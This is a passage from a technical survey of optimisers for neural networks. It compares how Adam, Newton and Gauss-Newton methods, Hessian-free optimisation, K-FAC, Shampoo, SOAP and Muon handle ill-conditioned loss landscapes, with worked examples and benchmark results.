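*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) measured how much Adam's rescaling improves the conditioning of small networks that each store a single image or shape. Each network takes a position as input and returns the colour there, or the distance to the shape's surface. SIREN, WIRE and FINER are designs with different activation functions. Training used exact gradients. The last column gives the diagonal's share of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries.

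| Problem | κ of the Hessian | κ after Adam's rescaling | Reduction | Diagonal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN with 35,000 parameters | 490 | 31 | 16× | 0.04 |
| SIREN, image | 1,600 | 99 | 16× | 0.09 |
| WIRE, image | 120,000 | 840 | 143× | 0.65 |
| FINER, image | 54,000 | 61 | 887× | 0.98 |
| SIREN, shape | 8,900 | 24 | 372× | 0.06 |
| FINER, shape | 1,000 | 6.9 | 146× | 0.58 |
| Multi-saddle benchmark | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.3× | 0.02 |

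On the networks, Adam's rescaling reduced κ by factors ranging from 16 to 887. On the multi-saddle benchmark, an artificial function whose steep directions mix many parameters, it barely reduced κ, which remained at 1.5 million. Momentum would at best reduce the dependence on κ to its square root, about 1,200. Second-order methods reached much lower final losses on this benchmark.

Podorozhny uses the diagonal share to tell the two situations apart, but his figures show that it is a poor guide. The SIREN shape network has a share of only 0.06, yet the rescaling cut its κ 372-fold. The condition numbers are also rough. He defines κ as the largest eigenvalue divided by the absolute value of the lowest, and reports a κ of 54,000 for the FINER image network. He also reports that 19% of that network's eigenvalues are negative and larger in size than a thousandth of the largest one, which would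 put κ below 1,000, so the two figures cannot both describe the same Hessian.

On four of the six networks, Adam did about as well as the second-order methods or reached the limit of machine precision. On the FINER image network it did neither, although its effective κ was only 61. Podorozhny attributes this to a saddle, where Adam's steps became tiny while the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues. The gradient had almost no component along the directions of negative curvature, so rescaling it could not produce a step along them. A method that uses negative curvature directly could still move.

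He measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where an increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller mean squared error. Adam reached 67.7 decibels after 100,000 steps and 78.2 after a million, while the second-order method reached 133.5. But Adam's million steps took 70 minutes and the second-order run took 4.8 hours, and Adam was still improving with more steps. Extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a two-hour second-order run reached 125.5 decibels. The difference hardly matters in practice for this image, because both reconstructions look identical to the original.

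### Rare tokens

Adam's biggest success is with transformers, where it usually trains language models much faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when SGD uses momentum. One early explanation was that the gradient noise in language models has more extreme values, and that Adam's division reduces their effect. But Frederik Kunstner and colleagues showed in 2023 that the gap also appears with exact gradients, so noise can't be the main cause.

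Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, point instead to the large differences in how often words occur. Each token is a class for the model to predict, and the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. They trained a small GPT-2 model and split the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the groups of rare tokens, while Adam made progress on all ten groups.

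Their simplest model gives each class its own parameter wₖ and the loss ½πₖwₖ², where πₖ is the frequency of the class. The Hessian is diagonal with entries πₖ, so κ = 10,000 when there are 10,000 classes with frequencies proportional to 1/k. With η = 1/π₁, the error in class k is multiplied by 1 − 1/k at each step. After 100 steps, the 100th class still has 37% of its error and the 1,000th has 90%. Classes beyond the 100th make up 47% of the data, so the average loss falls slowly. In a problem with two classes split 99 to 1, the rare class would barely affect the average.

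Real output layers develop a similar structure, although they are not quadratic. Each class has its own row of weights, and an example with input x contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the curvature of that row, where p is the probability that the model gives to the class. At the start all the classes have the same p, so all the rows have the same curvature. Once the model recognises the examples of a class, most of the row's curvature comes from those examples, and it becomes proportional to πₖ. The row's gradient is then also proportional to πₖ, so gradient size tracks curvature and Adam's P does roughly what the Hessian's diagonal would do.

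The match depends on the batch size. If a class is so rare that most batches don't contain it, the mean squared gradient of its row is proportional to πₖ, so √v is proportional only to √πₖ. This is the noisy case again, in which rescaling reduces κ from 10,000 to 100. This dependence on batch size is consistent with the earlier finding that Adam's rescaling removed the steep head of a language model's spectrum only at the largest batch size.

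To test whether imbalance causes the gap, Kunstner and colleagues added it to image data. They took the ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and created about 10,000 new classes with five images each by copying images and adding a barcode in the corner. On the original digits, full-batch gradient descent and Adam both drove the loss to zero. After the new classes were added, making up half the data, gradient descent made almost no progress on them, while Adam learned both halves. They got similar results with an image classifier on photographs and with a linear model on random inputs. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD. This is strong evidence that imbalance can cause the gap, though they don't claim it is the only cause.

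### Differences between blocks of the Hessian

In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the Hessian. They first compared its full spectrum in transformers and in convolutional image classifiers, which SGD trains about as well as Adam does, and found that the spectra were similar. They then computed a separate spectrum for each block of parameters, such as the embedding layer or one of the matrices in an attention layer. These spectra were similar across blocks in the image classifiers but differed widely in transformers.

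The average distance between block spectra was about 0.1 for the convolutional networks, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for a vision transformer. SGD fell further behind Adam as the distance grew. When training started from pre-trained weights, the distance for GPT-2 was only 19, and SGD reached a similar loss to Adam's, though more slowly.

To isolate the effect of how curvatures are arranged across blocks, they compared gradient descent and Adam on two quadratics with the same nine eigenvalues, between 1 and 5,000, and therefore the same κ. In the first, the blocks have curvatures {1, 2, 3}, {99, 100, 101} and {4998, 4999, 5000}. In the second, each block contains a small, a medium and a large curvature, such as {1, 99, 4998}. Gradient descent was far slower than Adam on the first and about as fast on the second. Adam has the advantage on the first because a separate learning rate for each block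 removes nearly all the unevenness there, but almost none in the second.

In the first problem, Adam won by matching the scales of the blocks to each other, even though its rescaling made the condition number within each block 7 to 19 times worse on average. Adam-mini, which Zhang's thesis summary describes, builds on this observation. It averages the squared gradients over each block, such as a row of a weight matrix, and uses one learning rate for the whole block. This halves the memory Adam needs for its running averages, with results as good as Adam's or better. Most of the per-parameter detail in v therefore seems unnecessary.

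The thesis also explains why a diagonal P can work on networks. On random quadratics with dense Hessians, a well-tuned Adam was slower than gradient descent, and its rescaling became more effective as the Hessians came closer to diagonal. In real networks, however, most of the curvature concentrates during training in blocks along the Hessian's diagonal, each covering the weights into one unit.

These two explanations overlap. Zhang trained a small transformer on 256 tokens with very uneven frequencies and found one Hessian block per token in both the embedding and the output layer. The size of each block was related to how often its token occurred. In the output layer, the differences between blocks appeared only during training, as the analysis of rare classes predicts. In these layers, token frequency affects the optimiser by causing differences between blocks.

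### Testing the explanations against each other

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared the explanations under one training recipe. They tuned the learning rate and momentum and limited the length of the gradient for both optimisers. In one experiment, they trained a language model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens, using Adam for some layers and SGD for the others.

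| Layers trained with Adam | Final training loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output | 3.780 | 69% |
| Output and normalisation | 3.737 | 83% |
| Output, normalisation and embedding | 3.719 | 88% |
| All | 3.683 | 100% |

The output layer alone accounts for more than two thirds of the gap. It has a separate row of weights for every token, so this result fits the rare-token explanation better than one based on attention. Replacing the attention layers with convolutions also didn't remove the gap.

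But SGD can lag behind Adam even without rare tokens. A transformer trained on the human genome still ended with a loss about 11% higher under SGD, although its vocabulary had only five symbols, which occur about equally often apart from the marker for unread bases. Imbalanced data also doesn't always produce a large gap. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues repeated one of the experiments on imbalanced photographs with a vision transformer and found a gap of 0.183, but a more modern version of the network, together with the limit on gradient length, reduced it to 0.012.

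Differences between the parts of a network are not sufficient for Adam to beat SGD either. On ImageNet-21K, a large and varied image collection, a vision transformer reached a 12% lower loss with SGD than with Adam, although a vision transformer had the largest differences between blocks in the earlier measurements. The two models differ in size, data and training recipe, so this result weakens the explanation without refuting it. On the same images, SGD was 13% better on a standard convolutional network, but Adam was 12% better after three changes to the network's design: layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, a smoother activation function, and convolutions that treat each channel separately.

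The most consistent pattern is that, with the number of training examples fixed, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam on text, images, molecules and genomes. This would be expected if gradient noise sets the learning rate at small batch sizes and curvature sets it at large ones, because Adam's rescaling corrects only for curvature. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD was largest for images. However, Adam did better at every batch size on the genome, and SGD still did better with a batch of 65,536 images on the standard convolutional network.

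Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also derive a condition for such a crossover, using sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. A sign step moves all n parameters by the same amount, so if the Hessian is diagonal, the curvature term in the loss change is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures. For a plain gradient step, that term is at most proportional to the largest curvature. Their upper bound on the error is lower for plain gradient steps at every batch size if the sum exceeds the largest curvature by more than a factor of about n^(1/3). Otherwise the bound is lower for sign descent, either at every batch size or once the batch is large enough.

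For the language model with 168 million parameters, n^(1/3) is about 550. Suppose the power laws measured in the tail of its spectrum held for the whole spectrum. For the Gauss-Newton matrix G, the sum would then be about 29 times the largest eigenvalue, which is below 550 and favours sign descent. For the full Hessian H, it would be about 2,200 times the largest eigenvalue, which favours plain gradient descent. Adam's success on language models agrees with the figure for G, but this is weak support, because the curvature of a real network is not diagonal and the method with the smaller upper bound need not have the smaller error.

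## Newton's method and its affordable approximations

When the steep and flat directions each mix many parameters, no diagonal preconditioner can separate them. Newton's method can, because it uses the whole Hessian as the preconditioner:

θ ← θ − H⁻¹g

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹, which makes the effective condition number 1, however large κ was. The gradient's component along the eigenvector qᵢ is λᵢcᵢ, and multiplying by H⁻¹ divides it by λᵢ. This leaves cᵢ, the exact distance to the minimum in that direction. If all the eigenvalues are positive, one step with η = 1 reaches the minimum of any quadratic.

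The rotated valley ½(50.5x² − 99xy + 50.5y²) has κ = 100, and no diagonal preconditioner can reduce it. At (1, 0) the gradient is (50.5, −49.5). Newton's method multiplies this gradient by H⁻¹ to get the step (1, 0), then subtracts that step from the starting point to reach the minimum at the origin.

On other losses, Newton's method steps to the minimum of the second-order Taylor approximation at the current point, then repeats. Close to a minimum of a smooth loss where the Hessian's eigenvalues are all positive, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Martens and Sutskever, in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, add a line search that can shorten the step but defaults to its full length.

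### What stops it working on large networks

A model with 150 million parameters has a Hessian with 2.25 × 10¹⁶ entries, which take up 90 petabytes at 4 bytes each. Solving for the Newton step with n parameters takes on the order of n³ operations, here more than 10²⁴. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need over 30 years for a single step.

Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, computes the exact Newton step faster and without storing H by exploiting the chain of layers that backpropagation uses. The computation grows linearly with the number of layers but with the cube of the number of parameters per layer. A single 1024 × 1024 weight matrix has about a million parameters, and the cube of that is about 10¹⁸. The method therefore suits very deep, narrow networks. Rahimi warns that its elimination scheme is prone to numerical instability.

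Newton's method moves uphill along directions of negative curvature. In a mode with λ < 0, dividing the gradient λc by λ still gives c, so the step goes to c = 0, which is now the maximum along that mode. For example, the loss ½(x² − y²) is −0.495 at (0.1, 1). Newton's step from there lands on the saddle at the origin and raises the loss to 0, while gradient descent with η = 0.1 moves to (0.09, 1.1) and lowers it to −0.60. Adam can also stall near a saddle, because the gradient there may have almost no component along the directions of negative curvature.

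Small eigenvalues also amplify errors. If a mode has curvature 0.001 and the batch gradient along it is off by 0.01, Newton's step is off by 10. Estimating the curvature as 0.0001 instead of 0.001 makes the step ten times too long, and estimating it as −0.001 sends the step in the wrong direction.

### Damping

The usual remedy is to add a positive number δ to every eigenvalue:

θ ← θ − (H + δI)⁻¹g

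Adding δ to every eigenvalue λ of the Hessian is the same as adding a penalty ½δ‖v‖² on the length of the step v to the quadratic approximation. The step divides each mode's gradient by λ + δ, so the mode keeps δ/(λ + δ) of its displacement from the minimum. One step removes almost all the displacement in modes with λ much larger than δ, and very little in modes with λ much smaller than δ.

The table shows the effect on a quadratic with eigenvalues from 0.01 to 100, so κ = 10,000. The last column gives the largest factor by which the step multiplies an error in the gradient.

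| Damping δ | Effective condition number | Displacement left in the flattest mode after one step | Largest error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 99.99% | 0.01 |

When the damping δ lies well between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, the effective condition number is about δ/λmin. When δ is very large, the method approaches plain gradient descent with η = 1/δ. Martens and Sutskever warn that too much damping produces very reliable updates that are too small to be useful. A common rule adjusts δ during training by comparing the actual fall in the loss with the fall the quadratic predicted, raising δ if the actual fall was much smaller and lowering it if the two agree well.

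Negative eigenvalues make the trade-off much worse, because the quadratic has a minimum only if δ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative one. If that magnitude equals λmax, as in some of the language-model spectra, δ must exceed λmax. The effective condition number is then still about half of κ or more, so Newton's method loses most of its advantage over gradient descent.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

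Replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G removes the negative eigenvalues. For one training example, let z be the list of network outputs, J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and ∇ℓ the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient is g = Jᵀ∇ℓ. Both factors depend on θ, so differentiating again gives two terms:

H = JᵀSJ + Σₐ (∂ℓ/∂zₐ) ∇²zₐ

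Here S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and the sum runs over the outputs. The first term, averaged over the examples, is G. The sum is the remainder R, which contains the curvature of the network itself.

For any direction v, the curvature of G is vᵀGv = (Jv)ᵀS(Jv), averaged over the examples. With the squared loss ½‖z − t‖², S is the identity and this equals ‖Jv‖². With cross-entropy, S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p lists the predicted probabilities. Writing w for Jv, the curvature is

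Σₐ pₐwₐ² − (Σₐ pₐwₐ)²

which is the variance of w when p gives the probability of each entry. Neither expression can be negative. The same holds for every loss that is convex in the outputs.

A network with one parameter θ and output θ² shows how Newton's method and Gauss-Newton differ. With the loss ½(θ² − 1)², the second derivative is 6θ² − 2, and the Gauss-Newton part is 4θ². At θ = 0.3 the second derivative is −1.46, so Newton's method steps to −0.07, close to the local maximum at 0. Gauss-Newton steps to 1.82, 1.18 and then 1.01, approaching the minimum at 1. Its first step overshoots and raises the loss from 0.41 to 2.65, so the method still needs damping or a line search.

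Martens and Sutskever report that G tends to work much better than H in practice and needs much weaker damping. G still needs some damping because many of its eigenvalues are zero or nearly zero. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses what happens as δ goes to zero and the computer ignores eigenvalues below a fixed cutoff. Error modes with eigenvalues above the cutoff then all shrink at the same rate, while the rest do not change. The analysis assumes that the network stays nearly linear in its parameters.

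### Hessian-free optimisation

James Martens showed in 2010 how to take damped Gauss-Newton steps without storing G. Hessian-free optimisation finds the step v by solving

(G + δI)v = −g

with conjugate gradients, which need only products of G with a vector. Each product takes three operations: push the vector forward through the linearised network to get Jv, multiply by S, and backpropagate the result. Together they take a small multiple of the computation for one gradient.

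Computing each step with conjugate gradient moves the ill-conditioning from the outer loop to the inner one. If the eigenvalues of G run from 0 to 100, damping of 1 gives the inner problem a condition number of 101, and conjugate gradient needs at most 73 steps to cut the error a millionfold. With damping of 0.01, the condition number is 10,001 and it may need up to 726 steps. Weaker damping gives better outer steps, but each one takes longer to compute. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026) suggests preconditioning the inner solver for this reason.

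In practice the solver stops early. Martens ended it when the most recent tenth of the inner steps (or the last ten, if that was more) had contributed less than 0.01% of the total progress on the quadratic. Stopping earlier sometimes gives a better step, because conjugate gradients usually reach the flat directions last, and the quadratic is least reliable there. The solver has to use the same batch for every product, because the theory assumes a fixed matrix. When Martens and Sutskever drew a new batch for each product, conjugate gradients sometimes diverged.

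Hessian-free optimisation trained deep and recurrent networks on which gradient descent had seemed to stop completely. Martens and Sutskever say it needs about a hundred updates, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for stochastic gradient descent. But each update takes far more computation, and stochastic gradient descent can make progress using only a tiny fraction of a large data set. They also note that stochastic gradient descent works well on very deep networks when it is used with careful initialisation and strong momentum.

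### Quasi-Newton methods

Quasi-Newton methods estimate curvature from gradients that the optimiser has already computed. If a step s changes the gradient by y, then y = Hs on a quadratic with Hessian H. In the valley ½(x₁² + 100x₂²), the step from (1, 1) to (0.99, 0) changes the gradient from (1, 100) to (0.99, 0). Dividing sᵀy by sᵀs gives a curvature of about 99.99 along the step.

The best-known quasi-Newton method is BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. It keeps a matrix B as an estimate of the Hessian H and corrects it after every step so that Bs = y, where s is the step and y is the resulting change in the gradient. It can update the inverse of B directly, which takes on the order of n² operations for n parameters instead of n³. The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, stores only recent pairs of s and y. Storing 100 pairs takes 200 vectors the size of the parameter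 list, which is a lot of memory for a language model but little for a small network.

Both versions rely on accurate gradients. If the step s is short and the two gradients come from different batches, most of their difference y can be noise. The correction also requires sᵀy to be positive, so L-BFGS usually uses a line search that ensures this.

### K-FAC, Shampoo and SOAP

Most second-order methods for large networks treat each weight matrix separately and ignore the curvature between layers. Even so, the block of G for one 1024 × 1024 weight matrix W has 1.1 × 10¹² entries. K-FAC, which Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, approximates this block with two small matrices.

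Let h be a layer's incoming activations on one example and b the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for W is then bhᵀ. If one draws the labels from the model's own predictions, the block of G is the average of hhᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

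A = average of hhᵀ, B = average of bbᵀ, block ≈ A ⊗ B

This would be exact if the activations were independent of the derivatives. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the product of the inverses, so the update is simply

W ← W − ηB⁻¹ΓA⁻¹

where Γ is the layer's gradient written as a matrix. The two factors hold 2.1 million entries in place of 1.1 × 10¹², and inverting them takes about 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹⁸. Multiplying by A⁻¹ corrects for uncentred, unequally scaled or correlated activations, which are the same problems that centring and whitening address.

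Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, builds its factors from ordinary gradients:

L ← β₂L + (1 − β₂)ΓΓᵀ
R ← β₂R + (1 − β₂)ΓᵀΓ
W ← W − η(L + εI)^(−p) Γ (R + εI)^(−p)

The original version of Shampoo used p = 1/4 and summed the products instead of averaging them. Many later versions use p = 1/2. Doubling all the gradients leaves the step unchanged with p = 1/4, as in Adam, but halves it with p = 1/2. Users of p = 1/2 therefore commonly take only the step's direction from Shampoo and its length from Adam, which is called grafting.

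SOAP, by Nikhil Vyas and colleagues, runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system. It takes the eigenvectors of L and R as the columns of Q_L and Q_R and computes

W ← W − η Q_L Adam(Q_LᵀΓQ_R) Q_Rᵀ

The rotation roughly removes the correlations between rows and between columns, so a separate learning rate for each entry makes more sense. If the rotations are the identity, SOAP is the same as Adam.

The three methods differ on a linear model with one output and two centred inputs of correlation 0.99, whose Hessian has κ = 199. Adam doesn't change this, because both weights have gradients of the same typical size. If noise dominates the gradients, R is proportional to the Hessian and L is a single number. Shampoo then reduces κ to 53 with p = 1/4 and to 14 with p = 1/2. SOAP divides by the square root of each curvature and also reduces κ to 14. K-FAC inverts A itself and reduces κ to 1, which would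 also make it the most sensitive to errors in the flat direction.

For a square matrix W, SOAP stores six matrices of W's size, while Adam stores two. If one side is four times as long as the other, SOAP needs more than five times Adam's memory. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) found that, on a language model with 760 million parameters, SOAP used 4.5 times as much optimiser memory as AdamW (Adam with a separate weight penalty) and took 2.3 times as long per step. A simplified version with only one of the two factors used half of SOAP's memory and took 17% longer per step than AdamW. Its validation loss was 2.796, compared with 2.791 for SOAP and 2.847 for AdamW.

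To save time, the standard SOAP code recomputes the eigenvectors only every ten steps or so and leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that these shortcuts cause loss spikes in large-batch training. The oscillations died out in a model with 621 million parameters, but a model with 8 billion parameters diverged. Updating the eigenvectors at every step fixed the problem only when the calculation also included the current gradient. They also adopted a different rule for the factors, which reduces the factors' condition number to its square root.

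Damping also matters for Shampoo, although the damping constant ε looks like a numerical detail. *Clarifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared Shampoo with Muon, which also works on whole weight matrices, by training a language model with 320 million parameters. At the larger of the two batch sizes, Shampoo with p = 1/4 and the default ε of 10⁻¹² reached a validation perplexity of 26.13, worse than Muon's 25.68. Tuning ε lowered Shampoo's perplexity to 25.36, better than Muon's.

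### How much the approximations give up

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) asked how many training steps an almost exact Gauss-Newton method would need. They trained language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters on web text, starting every run from a checkpoint trained with AdamW on 5% of the usual token budget.

At every update, the method replaces the network with its linear approximation and the loss with its second-order approximation. The minimum of the resulting quadratic is θ − G⁻¹g, which the method approaches by running many small-batch steps of Muon on the quadratic, without ever forming G. A line search then evaluates the real loss at the full step and at four shorter ones, the shortest a quarter as long. The layerwise version solves a separate quadratic for each layer with the other layers fixed, merges the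 results and applies the line search to the combined step.

The main comparison counts the steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25. It uses batches so large that increasing them further would not have reduced the number of steps.

| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps to loss 3.25 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
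| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

Ignoring the curvature between layers raised the number of steps by a factor of only 1.4, while SOAP needed 3.7 times as many steps as the layerwise method. So most of SOAP's extra steps come from how it approximates the curvature within layers. The cause may be the Kronecker structure, the use of gradient statistics instead of G, or the use of the square root in place of the inverse, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

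Preconditioning helped most with large batches, as in the comparisons of Adam with SGD. When every method trained the larger model on 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss-Newton did about equally well up to batches of 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. AdamW needed batches of 1.2 million tokens to reach 3.4.

Keeping the real cross-entropy loss on the linearised network, instead of its quadratic approximation, gave almost the same results without needing the line search. The line search may therefore be correcting for places where the quadratic approximation is poor.

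The step counts do not measure speed. With inner batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a 240-million-token update contains about 1,800 Muon steps that must run one after another, so the 54 updates contain almost 100,000. SOAP's gradient over 240 million tokens can in principle run in parallel on many machines. Abreu and colleagues put their implementation at roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the run times they list show a larger gap. With the smaller model, the ordinary optimisers took 2 to 3 hours on one GPU and Gauss-Newton took 1 to 2 days. With the larger model, the ordinary optimisers took 6 to 20 hours on one GPU and Gauss-Newton took 1 to 3 days on four.

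The models in the experiment are also small, and the layerwise version ran only at the three largest batch sizes. The inner loop does not find the exact minimum, so a better solver might need even fewer steps. The experiment used only the full inverse of G, and a smaller power of the inverse might work better. The results are best read as a target for methods that need less computation.

### Wall-clock time

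The AlgoPerf competition measured how long each entry took to train each of eight networks to a fixed validation result, using identical machines with eight GPUs. Under the main set of rules, each entry could try five hyperparameter settings per task, chosen from a search space that had to be the same for all tasks.

The winner used a distributed version of Shampoo. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that it was about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, a variant of Adam with Nesterov momentum. The table gives each time as a fraction of the time allowed.

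| Task | NAdamW baseline | Shampoo | Fastest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | not reached | not reached | 0.97 |
| Image classification, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Speech recognition, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
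| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Shampoo won by doing consistently well. It was the fastest entry on only two tasks, took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation, and was only about 2% faster on average than the second-place entry. That average also treats entries that missed a target as if they had reached it just after time ran out. Still, the result is good evidence that a non-diagonal preconditioner can save more time than its extra computation takes.

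It did so partly by simplifying the method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) had found that distributed Shampoo took 1.5 to 2 times as long per step as usual. According to *Purifying Shampoo* (2025), the winning entry took its step lengths from Adam and refreshed its preconditioner only every 100 steps.

The next round doesn't settle the matter. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) covers only entries that had to use one fixed configuration for all nine tasks. A version of AdamW came first, but none of these 13 entries used Shampoo, SOAP or K-FAC.

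*Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that SOAP reached an 18% lower loss than AdamW after the same number of epochs. But each SOAP epoch took 1.72 times as long, so its advantage was much smaller for the same running time.

### Larger language models

Most comparisons of optimisers on language models measure speed in tokens rather than hours. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimisers separately on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest were all methods that multiply the gradient by matrices, including SOAP, Muon and Kron, another method with Kronecker factors. Their speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times on the smallest model to 1.1 times on the largest. Muon did best with smaller token budgets, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times the usual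 budget.

Baseline tuning explains many of the larger claimed speedups. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for many new optimisers. Wen and colleagues compare optimisers by tokens used because they expect good code to keep the extra time per step below 10%, but SOAP's measured overhead above is far larger.

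Eschenhagen and colleagues found that Shampoo consistently led at similar sizes. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its best version reached a perplexity of 14.85, against 15.11 for Muon and 15.96 for AdamW. They recomputed every matrix root exactly at every step to isolate the effect of the algorithm, so their results are an upper limit on what a practical version would achieve. EShampoo, a close relative of SOAP, did not beat plain Shampoo.

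Khona and colleagues compared the optimisers at a much larger scale, on models with up to 30 billion parameters (3 billion of them active for any one token) and batches of up to 100 million tokens. SOAP and Muon stayed stable and kept their quality at the largest batches, while AdamW got worse. SOAP, with the researchers' corrections, did slightly better than Muon for most of the run. That small gap is uncertain because they matched the typical size of the updates across optimisers instead of tuning each learning rate separately, and they did not tune ε.

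The advantage of matrix methods shrinks with model size in one study and persists at 30 billion parameters in another. Batch size probably explains part of the difference. Khona and colleagues used at least 24 million tokens per batch, while the tuned batches of Wen and colleagues started at 400,000 tokens, and gradient noise limits every optimiser more in smaller batches.

### Physics-informed networks

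A physics-informed neural network learns the solution of a differential equation as a function of position and time. Its loss measures how badly the output violates the equation at a set of sample points, with added terms for the boundary and initial conditions. The loss therefore contains derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs, which make the conditioning far worse.

Suppose a model approximates a function on an interval by a sum of waves aₖ sin(kx), with k from 1 to 100 and the amplitudes aₖ as its parameters. If the squared loss compares the function with the target, every amplitude has the same curvature and κ = 1. If the loss instead compares the second derivative with the target, each wave is multiplied by k² and its curvature by k⁴, so the fastest wave has 10⁸ times the curvature of the slowest. A diagonal preconditioner would fix this in the toy model, because each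 wave has its own parameter. In a network, every weight affects many waves, as in the rotated valley, so rescaling individual weights helps much less.

*Physics-Informed Neural Network Surrogate for Oxygen Vacancy Dynamics* (2026) cites condition numbers around 10¹⁶ for such losses. That is about the largest ratio double precision can resolve, so rounding may have determined part of the figure. AliAhmad and Shukla point out that forming JᵀJ to compute the step squares the condition number of J, so in double precision any singular value below about 10⁻⁸ of the largest is lost. They avoid this by working with the singular values of J directly.

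Second-order methods suit these problems for other reasons too. The networks often have only thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, so even a full matrix fits in memory. The sample points can stay fixed, which removes the gradient noise. Users also want very accurate solutions, and the slowest modes matter most at high accuracy.

The common recipe is to start with Adam and finish with L-BFGS. *Complementary, Not Cumulative* (2026), a study of fluid flow past an obstacle, explains that Adam makes fast progress early but often fails to converge tightly. Its L-BFGS phase keeps all the sample points fixed so that repeated evaluations during the line search are consistent. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) notes that interest has focused on quasi-Newton methods and that exact Newton methods remain almost unexplored, even though these networks are small enough for them.

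The results mostly favour second-order methods. Sifan Wang and colleagues applied SOAP to ten test equations in 2025 and reported errors 2 to 10 times smaller than those of existing methods. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) lists eight recent practical studies in which Gauss-Newton, Newton or quasi-Newton methods beat first-order ones on scientific problems. It also proves convergence for very wide networks that solve linear equations.

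But a quasi-Newton method may not help in practice, even when a problem is ill-conditioned in theory. *Warped Numerical Calabi-Yau Metrics* (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units on a problem from string theory, using 30 epochs of Adam and then 40 of L-BFGS. Switching to L-BFGS hardly improved the loss, and each epoch took 20 seconds instead of 5, so longer training with Adam was a better use of the time.

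## Muon and what conditioning explains of its speed

Muon (short for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz") works on whole weight matrices, as Shampoo and K-FAC do, but it stores only a momentum buffer and never estimates the Hessian. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Muon* for a network's hidden layers and left the remaining parameters to AdamW. Some of the evidence fits the common explanation that Muon is fast because it corrects for ill-conditioning, taking equally large steps along directions where gradient descent takes very unequal ones. But the condition number alone doesn't predict when Muon is faster.

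### One step of Muon

For a weight matrix W with gradient Γ, Muon keeps a momentum matrix of the same shape:

M ← βM + Γ

Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the u's are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and so are the v's. The numbers σ are the singular values. Each piece changes the layer's response to one input direction v by an amount σ along one output direction u. Muon keeps the directions and replaces every singular value with 1:

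W ← W − η(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …) = W − ηUVᵀ

The columns of U and V are the vectors u and v. Mathematicians call UVᵀ the polar factor of M.

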